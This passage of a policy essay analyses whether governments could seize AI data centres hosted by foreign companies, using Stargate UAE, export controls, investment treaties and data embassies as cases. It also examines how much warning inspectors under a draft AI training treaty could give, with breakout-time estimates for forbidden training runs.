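| The others will act together | Nobody knows |
| No state has a large hidden stock | Partly, since large data centres are hard to hide but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips |
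| Seizure is unmistakable | Yes, if a government expels the staff or inspectors of a large site |
| Stocks are small and unsuited to dangerous uses | No, because the same chips do ordinary and dangerous work |
| The seizer needs a long time to benefit | Sometimes, since training a model takes time but captured weights can run at once |
| The leading state will accept the transition | There is no sign of it yet |

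Compute has no equivalent of denatured fuel, which matters most to a state worried about a sudden seizure. The consultants wanted the Authority's material to need months of further work before anyone could put it in a bomb, but a data centre can switch from serving ordinary customers to a forbidden training run within a day.

But the transition could be easier for compute than for uranium plants, because the total is growing so fast. Suppose one country has 75% of the world's compute, the total grows 2.5-fold a year, and the country agrees to take only a fifth of the new chips. After two years, the world has 625 units for every 100 it started with, and that country has 180 of them, or about 29%. It has given up no chips and more than doubled its supply, but seizing the chips it hosts would no longer give it more compute than the other countries combined, provided they stayed united. Its government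 would have to accept losing its lead, though, and the American share currently seems to be growing.

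## What protects a data centre built in another country today?

Companies already build AI data centres in foreign countries, and no international authority owns or guards them. They rely for protection on investment treaties, commercial contracts, export licences and, in a few places, laws that give foreign data a form of diplomatic immunity. Governments developed most of these protections for oil fields, factories and archives. The most ambitious project that depends on them is in Abu Dhabi, where the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed in May 2025 to create a huge campus of data centres.

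### Who controls the Abu Dhabi campus?

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE. The campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati technology company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest of the campus is still only planned. The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in 2026. By August, Khazna, the Emirati company building the data centres, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was fitting them out, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

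The Decoder reported that G42 is paying for Stargate UAE and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

| What the site needs | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Land, police and military defence | The UAE |
| Money and buildings | G42 and Khazna |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Chips | Nvidia, under American export rules |
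| Electricity | Emirati power companies |

The UAE could therefore take over Stargate UAE without soldiers or a decree of expropriation, by telling G42 to end its contracts with the American operators and by cancelling their engineers' passes. The partners have not published those contracts, and neither government has published terms covering a takeover by the UAE. A month after the May 2025 deal, American officials had not settled the security conditions for exporting the chips or how to enforce the agreement, according to unnamed sources cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

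Nothing suggests that the UAE plans a takeover. Its ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that the country was "all in on American tech" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). But the site should last for decades, and governments can change their minds.

### What the export rules require

The United States controls where Nvidia's best chips go, so it can refuse to supply a host that misbehaves. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that when American officials approved sales of advanced chips to G42 in late 2025, the company had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

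Washington relaxed its rules in July 2026. The Commerce Department's new regulation, which the Federal Register published as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE or transfer them within it. But it exempts approved recipients, as long as everyone who will use the chips is also approved. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), lists them:

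- eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and their subsidiaries;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list;
- the UAE's government agencies, including its defence ministry and armed forces, though not state-owned companies.

The last exemption makes the regulation a weak safeguard against the host. If the defence ministry took the chips at Stargate UAE for its own use, the transfer apparently wouldn't need a licence, because the ministry is already an approved recipient. Washington would have to rely on its separate controls on dangerous uses and users, or change the regulation. It could do that quickly, since export rules don't need the advance notice and public comment that most American regulations do.

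The threat of losing future chips can deter a host more or less, depending on how far construction has got. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described this problem for mines and oil fields as an "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds anything, the host needs it and offers good terms. Once the company has spent money it can't recover, the host can demand better terms for itself.

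To apply this to compute, suppose the UAE is allowed to use half of Stargate UAE's eventual 1,000 megawatts and would get no more chips after a seizure.

| Capacity installed | If the UAE seizes it now | If the UAE waits for completion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 200 MW | 500 MW |
| 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |

Until the site is half built, the UAE gets more compute by waiting than by seizing the site. After that, seizure gives it more, at least for a while. But unlike an oil field, a data centre soon needs new equipment. If the next generation of chips does more than twice as much work for the same electricity, half of an updated site is worth more than all of an outdated one. The bargain therefore becomes obsolete more slowly for compute than for oil, provided that the host cares about future years and can't buy comparable chips elsewhere.

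### Compensation, years later

Most countries have signed bilateral investment treaties, in which each state makes promises to the other's investors. The host state may expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt compensation at the investment's market value just before the taking. Many treaties also protect contracts and shares, so a company that operates a site without owning it may be able to bring a claim. The investor can take the host state to arbitration without asking its own government for help.

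Arbitrators often hear these cases under a 1965 convention administered by the World Bank. More than 150 states have agreed to enforce awards under the convention as if their own highest courts had made them. But that duty covers only the money that an award orders a state to pay. If arbitrators ordered the UAE to hand back a data centre, foreign courts would have no duty under the convention to enforce that order. A state can also claim immunity for much of its property abroad, such as embassies and military equipment.

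The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, so OpenAI and Oracle could not bring a treaty claim as American companies. Japan has had one in force since 2020, which might help SoftBank. An American company could invest through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. In 2015 arbitrators dismissed the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim against Australia because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after that point.

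Arbitration is also slow. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and arbitrators awarded the company about $8.7 billion in March 2019. Venezuela's attempt to annul the award failed in January 2025, and the company still had to find Venezuelan assets it could collect from.

Interest can make up for some of the delay, but the owner gets money for chips it may not be able to replace. Even reliable compensation would not always deter a government from seizing chips. Suppose the chips in a data centre have a market value of 100 but are worth 150 to a government that can't get an export licence. If it takes them and pays the full compensation the treaty requires, it has in effect forced a sale and is still 50 better off. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will ever pay, its expected gain is 100.

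Commercial contracts can fill some of the gaps. The parties can choose a neutral country's law, send disputes to arbitration abroad and have the host waive its immunity in advance. They can also agree that the foreign company may stop work at once if the host interferes. That is probably the most useful clause in a seizure, because the company can withdraw its engineers and software without breaching the contract. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it, so OpenAI might win damages from G42 and still have no claim against the government that gave G42 its orders.

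### Embassies for data

A data embassy is a place abroad where a state keeps its data under its own control, with legal protection granted by the host country. Estonia created the first under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. Estonia stores copies of important state records there, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre that Luxembourg's government runs. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's rooms without permission, and they may not search or requisition the equipment.

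Estonia wanted the copies mainly in case of a cyberattack or a Russian invasion. Luxembourg has no use for Estonia's land register, so the agreement has never been tested by a host that badly wanted the data it held.

Gulf states have proposed something similar to attract foreign customers. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi plans for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep their data and systems under their own national laws. Saudi Arabia published a draft law for such sites in April 2025. Bahrain had already gone further in 2018, when it decreed that foreign customers' data stored in its data centres can remain subject to the law of the customers' home countries.

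These arrangements work well against a common problem: a local court or ministry demanding a customer's files through ordinary legal procedures. They could protect model weights in the same way. But a government that intends to take the whole building has already decided to break the rules, and foreign law doesn't give the customer guards to stop it.

A host state can ignore even a real embassy's legal immunity. Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages in November 1979, and Iran's government then endorsed their actions. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages and return the building. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, after the United States agreed to unfreeze Iranian assets worth about $8 billion, but it never returned the building. Some of the frozen money went into an account that paid American companies for their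 losses in Iran. In that case, control over Iranian assets helped the United States more than the embassy's legal immunity did.

The UAE has far more to lose in this way than Iran did. The Commerce Department puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and the deal for Stargate UAE included a matching investment in American data centres, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. These investments can discourage seizure even if their terms don't mention it.

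### Which government can give orders?

A state normally has authority over everything on its territory, and it can also make rules for its own citizens and companies abroad. A data centre that an American company runs in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to both Emirati and American authority. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American providers must hand over data they control in response to a valid American order, even if the data is stored abroad.

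The two kinds of authority differ most in how a state can enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. So the US government can order OpenAI to stop running the cluster and punish it at home if it refuses, but it can't send federal marshals to unplug the machines. The UAE can send police to the building but has no authority over OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. If the UAE ordered the engineers to keep working and the US ordered them to stop, they would have to break one country's law. The company would probably obey the US, but an engineer with a home and family in Abu Dhabi might not.

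The United States has also begun to claim authority on a third basis, that the chips contain American technology. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on "remote access", meaning the use of chips over a network from another country. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the most advanced chips, but they have been renting them in foreign data centres. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s.

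The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. A foreign data centre that later starts renting to Chinese companies may need a new authorisation for chips it has already installed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must assume a licence is needed, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

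It is uncertain whether the department has this power. It used to advise cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as apparently expanding the department's authority to services that foreign companies provide.

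If the rule survives, it will give Washington a legal reason to act against a state that seizes chips and rents them to Chinese companies. It will do much less to deter a host state that keeps the chips for its own ministries. The UAE also keeps its favourable treatment. If a transfer of chips within the country needs a licence, the department will presume that it should grant one.

### What happened at Nexperia

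A recent dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows how a host country can take control of a foreign-owned company without occupying anything. Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's important decisions. No government had used the law in this way before. The minister said Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later, in a separate case that some of Nexperia's managers had brought, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares, but it could no longer use them to run Nexperia.

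China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. The ban disrupted supply because most of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the final step before sale. Within weeks carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the factory there stopped following its instructions.

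China began to allow some exports after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it. The suspension did not restore Wingtech's control, because the court's measures remained. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into how Nexperia had been run and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech has also threatened to bring a claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands.

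Each government ended up controlling the part of the company on its own soil. The same pattern appeared at Kaesong and the other shared sites, although the Netherlands acted through its courts and left the owner's title intact. China's response shows that a state seizing a company can be vulnerable through the parts it doesn't control. The Netherlands had the headquarters and some of the technology, but not the factory that finished the chips.

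A host that took over a data centre might face the same difficulty, but later. Carmakers felt the loss of Nexperia's chips within a month because they need a steady supply. Installed AI chips keep working for years after the last delivery, unless their maker can shut them off remotely.

### The strikes of March 2026

The first major attack on data centres abroad aimed to damage them, not seize them. On 1 March 2026, Iran sent drones against sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in retaliation for an American military operation. The drones directly struck two sites in the UAE, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

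Brookings reports that the drones damaged the buildings, interrupted their power supply and set off the fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. A safety system that works well against an ordinary electrical fire can therefore add to the harm from an attack. Cloud companies usually guard against failure by keeping copies of customers' data and services in several buildings in the same region. This assumes that the buildings won't all fail together, but an attacker can choose to hit more than one.

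No Iranian official ever controlled the sites, so a plan to make captured compute less useful would not have deterred the attack. Bahrain's 2018 law protecting foreign data also made no difference, because Iran made no request to a Bahraini court.

An investment treaty, such as the one between the United States and Bahrain, would not necessarily make the host pay either. Such treaties usually promise investors "full protection and security", but arbitrators have read this as a duty to take reasonable care. In 1990, in the first case under a bilateral investment treaty, they ordered Sri Lanka to compensate the part-owner of a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation against rebels. They did so because the government had failed to take sensible precautions, and they rejected the idea that it had guaranteed the farm's safety. A small country that tried to shoot down Iranian drones but missed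 some would therefore have a good defence.

Stargate UAE could be attacked next. An Iranian military video named it as a target in April. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could be attacked if the war resumed. The National cites a Reuters report from September that the UAE was redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground buildings, air defences and spare power and cooling. Khazna says all its existing data centres kept running through the fighting, but that may only be because Iran didn't aim at them.

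Smaller, scattered sites would be harder to destroy and harder for an invader to capture. But each one needs its own grid connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Scattering the sites also would not protect them from the UAE itself, since they would all still be on its territory. If the UAE's forces had to defend every site, they would also be in a position to seize every site. The strategic balance in the 1946 plan, by contrast, depended on spreading plants among several countries.

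### Pledges and threats from Washington

American policy on foreign data centres moved in two directions within a week in November 2026. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a joint statement on protecting AI supply chains, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI depends on, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration also calls for them to act together against economic coercion and to protect private investment. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that the signatories will set up working groups, and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands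 and the European Commission were expected to join.

A host that took over an American company's data centre would clearly go against the spirit of the reported commitments. But these are only commitments to cooperate and coordinate, and nobody has described a court that could hear a complaint or a penalty for a breach.

On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reported that he had not yet told his staff about the idea and that nobody knew how the government would enforce it. He also said he would not allow Google's planned $15 billion investment in Finland, according to a BBC report that TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* cites. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*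 (2026) points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump didn't say which projects he meant. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so such a tax would need their votes.

The threat may come to nothing, but it could still weaken the protection that American companies have abroad. A host holds off from seizing a data centre because it expects to get more chips later, and it has less reason to wait if the United States may cancel those deliveries anyway. In the earlier example, suppose 400 of the 1,000 megawatts are running and the UAE has the use of half, or 200. If it is sure that the rest will come, waiting gives it 500, which is better than the 400 it would get by seizing the site now. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance, waiting is worth 200 plus half of the other 300, or 350, and seizure becomes the better choice.

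The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* quotes business academics who think that the uncertainty may lead customers to look for more stable jurisdictions, and that the UAE could compete by running especially secure data centres. That would give the UAE a commercial reason not to seize foreign-owned sites, because a single seizure would ruin its reputation for security.

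### Is it worth building abroad?

The strongest reason to build in the Gulf is electricity. In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, and new AI sites can wait for years. The UAE plans its power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. But the full campus would raise the country's electricity use by a quarter, so most of that supply has yet to be built. American voters are also turning against data centres. By 20 November they had favoured limits in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by IBTimes UK.

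CSIS adds that the Gulf has money to invest and is well placed to serve users in Africa and Asia, and that its governments could turn to China if American companies stayed away. Shortly before the war with Iran, CSIS also warned that data centres would face the same risks as pipelines and refineries in the region.

Brookings, writing after the strikes, concludes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee the physical safety of compute. Reinforced buildings, jamming equipment and air defences are expensive and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Brookings also worries that if American companies come to rely on foreign sites that would be slow to replace, the hosts could use those sites as leverage in a crisis without seizing them.

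Brookings is right about the guarantee, but no site is guaranteed to be safe. A data centre in Tennessee is much safer from Iranian drones, though still within reach of its own government. A more useful question is how much a company or country would lose if it lost the site. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal about 0.7% of the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, and the whole campus about 17%. The United States could easily absorb the loss of the first 200 megawatts. Losing as much capacity as the whole campus would be very serious today, but the campus will be a smaller share of the world total by the time it is finished.

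The work a site does matters as much as its size. It helps to answer users' questions from nearby, while training can happen almost anywhere. Brookings therefore suggests deciding which work and assets can go to which countries, and on what conditions. A company could serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi with models that are already widely available, and keep its newest weights and most important training runs elsewhere. If the site were seized, the company would lose chips and revenue but keep its lead. The UAE might not accept that division, however, because it is helping to pay for a campus that costs more than $30 billion and wants to be a leading centre for AI.

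## How much warning would an AI treaty's inspectors give?

The protections for foreign-owned data centres do not cover chips that a country's own companies hold on its soil. Those are most of the world's chips, and a treaty limiting AI training would have to cover them. Most proposals for such a treaty rely on inspectors to count the chips and check how they are used.

How much warning inspectors could give depends on how a government breaks the treaty. It might run a secret data centre, or it might expel the inspectors from a declared one and keep using it openly. Inspectors make secret cheating harder, but they can't prevent an open takeover. The outcome then depends on how long the government needs to gain something from the chips, and whether others act before it does.

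### What the inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues have written one of the most detailed draft treaties. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that building superhuman AI with today's methods would lead to human extinction, so the draft is strict. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

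Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and put it in a facility declared to an international technical body. The limit is 16 because few individuals own that many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

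Afterwards, governments would also have to give the technical body a register of where the chips are, how many there are and how they are connected, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

Inspectors inside a site can learn a good deal without reading anyone's data. Power use and heat show whether the chips are busy. Traffic between chips suggests whether they are training a model or running a finished one, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links. If inspectors rerun a job the operator declared and get a different result, the declaration was probably false.

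Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals, including Scher and colleagues' draft and two long studies of verification from 2025: *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues. The table shows some of the measures that Koopmanschap and Barten found in each.

| Measure | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
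|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power and network measurements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptographic proof of what a company trained | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking newly made chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching electricity use for hidden sites | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gathering chips into monitored sites | Yes | No | No |

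The proposals overlap heavily on how to monitor a known site. Only Scher and colleagues would require countries to gather their chips together, which makes inspection easier but may also make a takeover more rewarding.

### How long would a forbidden training run take?

Breakout time is the time between an open violation and the moment the violator gains a usable advantage from it. For a violator that wants a new model, most of that is training time, which is the amount of computation in the training run divided by the speed of the chips.

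An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations (FLOP) a second in FP8, a format that saves time by storing numbers less precisely. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would do about 10²⁰ FLOP a second and pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.8 hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take them about 58 days.

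| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 81,000 (Huawei's Horinger site) | 3.4 hours | 71 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 15 minutes | 5.3 days |

The right-hand column gives the better estimate of breakout time. A government that trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP has broken the treaty but gained almost nothing, because dozens of models of that size already exist and anyone can download many of them. Even a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may only match rivals' models. If the government needed a run ten times larger than that to get ahead, it would take 19 months on 100,000 H100s and about 53 days on Colossus 2.

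These times leave out failed attempts, data preparation and testing, all of which would give others longer to respond. But a government could do much of the preparation in secret before it expelled the inspectors. Better algorithms would also shorten the run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Two more years at that rate would cut the 58 days to less than a week, which is why their draft restricts research as well as chips.

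A government that seized declared sites might not need to train a new model. The draft treaty lets companies keep running their existing models under supervision, so many of these sites would hold model weights that the government could use almost immediately.

Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superhuman AI by much, so they concentrated on training. But a model that can't do that can still give a state a military advantage. Dodge and Hochberg note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that an unreleased model from the American company Anthropic, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in operating systems and browsers, which the company disclosed in April 2026. A military that seized a model like that could start looking for weaknesses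 in its rivals' computers the same day.

The warning inspectors can give depends partly on how good AI is when the treaty takes effect. If the models on site are weak, a violator has to spend weeks or months training a better one, but if they are already dangerous, it can use them immediately. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for acting early, since a treaty that took effect after dangerous models existed would have to control how people used them as well as what they trained.

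### Finding a hidden data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, as better algorithms and hardware make dangerous work possible at smaller sites.

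Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like what a hospital or hotel has on its roof, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

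The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better.

Sales records can show who bought chips, even if they don't show where the chips went. In a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings for only 15%, but it had looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it hadn't traced to an owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

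A larger hidden site is easier to find but needs less time to finish a run. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10% chance each month of finding a site with 10,000 H100s and a 30% chance of finding one with 100,000. The small site needs 19 months for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it has about a 14% chance of finishing undetected. The large site needs less than two months and has about a 50% chance.

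Those figures are invented, and they cover only the time after the run begins. If the government also had to spend a year building the site, with the same monthly risk of discovery, the small site's chance of escaping discovery would fall to about 4% and the large one's to less than 1%. Inspectors and spies should therefore be fairly good at catching a secret project that starts after the treaty takes effect. They would be much less likely to catch a site that a government built and filled with chips before it signed. The 1946 plan had a similar problem with bombs made before the agreement.

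If one country suspects another, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that the other country hasn't declared. In the draft, the host must grant access within 24 hours. But the request needs the unanimous approval of the American-Chinese Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

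A refusal would itself be a warning. China could hardly veto an inspection of one of its own warehouses without convincing Washington that it was hiding something there. But governments also have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites, so an American president might have to decide what to do without knowing why China had refused.

### When a government sends the inspectors home

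Everyone would know immediately if a government expelled the inspectors, but by then the government would already have the chips. If it started a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s that day, other countries would have 58 days to respond, compared with the year or more that the planners of 1946 had counted on.

The draft's normal procedure would use up some of that time. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the others then ask for an inspection and the Council agrees at once, the host has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. A site as large as Colossus 2 could have finished by the end of those six days. But if a government expelled the inspectors, other countries would know without a formal inquiry, and the draft lets them act to protect themselves without waiting for the Council.

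Koopmanschap and Barten claim that their last resort, switching off the whole facility, "remains reliable" even in the worst case, but that depends on who is breaking the rules.

| Who breaks the treaty | Can anyone switch the site off? |
|---|---|
| A company, against its government's wishes | Yes, its government can |
| A local official protecting a favoured company | Yes, once the national government finds out |
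| The national government | Only if someone outside its control has a switch |

In Koopmanschap and Barten's worst case, inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Turning everything off solves that problem if the government cooperates. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover how to respond once someone has detected a violation.

The draft treaty allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely. But the Council acts only by consensus, so a member that broke the treaty could veto the order. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China each shut off the other's chips, which they left out because they wanted to keep the draft to minimal measures.

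A treaty could still lengthen the breakout time by making sites less suitable for training. The draft would let inspectors require slow links between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for large training runs. A government that took over such a site would have to rewire it before starting a large training run. If that took a month, the 58 days would become 88. Slow links would serve roughly the same purpose as the denatured fuel of 1946, and they might also prove less protective over time, because researchers are developing ways to train models over slow connections.

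Inspectors might also notice preparations. A government planning a takeover might move chips between sites, stockpile fast cables or recall engineers who had left AI research. The draft would let monitors track people who used to do restricted work, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large training run needs many skilled people, so a government would find it hard to prepare one without telling somebody who might object. But seizing a building and running the model already there would take far fewer people.

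Under the draft, a country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its chips first. That would be plenty of warning, but a country that planned to use the chips would have no reason to obey. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other countries had almost four years to respond, but neither negotiations nor the threat of sanctions stopped the test.

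Even so, inspectors who can't stop a takeover still make it less likely that one government will attack another on suspicion alone.

### Is it wise to gather the chips together?

The case for consolidation is that inspectors can't watch chips spread over thousands of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that in 2023 the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Gathering the chips into the larger sites would make the inspectors' work manageable. It would also make secret chips easier to recognise, because any sizeable cluster outside a declared site would be a violation, whatever its use. The 1946 plan treated uranium mines the same way.

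Scher and colleagues point out that gathering the chips also makes them easier for other countries to destroy if a government refuses to stop. They expect this risk to make governments hesitate before attempting a takeover.

But consolidation could make a country's chips easier for its government to seize and use. Suppose the country has a million H100-equivalents in 2,000 clusters of 500. Each cluster would need about 32 years to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To use the chips together, the government would have to raid 2,000 addresses, move everything and find somewhere to install it. If a treaty has already gathered the same chips into 20 sites of 50,000, each site could finish the run in under four months, and the government would have a register of every site.

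This danger is smaller than it looks for the United States and China, because companies have already put most of their chips in large data centres. Either government could already seize enough chips for a big training run. Consolidation would add relatively little to what it could take, and would make clusters much harder to hide. The danger is greater in a country whose chips are mostly in small clusters, where the treaty might create the first site worth seizing. The technical body could reduce this danger by requiring slow links wherever it brings small clusters together.

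Scher and colleagues considered two ways to leave less for a government to seize. One was to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them, so that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this would sacrifice too many useful services. The other was to put important sites in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner left the treaty. That would guard against violations by the treaty's main parties, but the third countries could seize the chips for themselves.

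The draft also lets the Council cap how many chips factories make each year. A cap would keep breakout times from shrinking as countries install more hardware. It would be unpopular with chipmakers and any country trying to catch up.

### The case that a party would cheat

Dodge, a defence analyst, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, think an AI treaty would be worse than useless. They argue that American companies would obey it because American courts would enforce it, while China's leaders would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China would sign mainly to slow the United States while it caught up.

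They also say that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any visible change in the equipment. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on one author's conversation with it. The argument is a good objection to rules about how people use finished models, but it is weaker against limits on training, which needs thousands of chips working together for days or weeks.

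Dodge and Hochberg's own solution also depends on knowing where chips are. They want the United States and its allies to deny China hardware and cloud access, including access to "the chips already in the wild". They admit that current controls leak, and mention three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Better tracking would help enforce either their policy or a treaty, and if nobody can track chips well enough for a treaty, export controls will leak too.

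Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are more troubling. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, but did not act firmly enough to stop it. More inspectors would not have changed that. The example supports the conclusion that warning is of little use unless governments have decided beforehand how they will respond, which is narrower than the conclusion Dodge and Hochberg draw.

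The United States and China would also each fear that the other might cheat. Because the United States has far more compute than China, it could train a much larger model, much sooner, if it expelled the inspectors. Chinese officials may also remember that the United States withdrew from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying Russia was cheating. To last, an inspection system would have to satisfy China as well as the United States.

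### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

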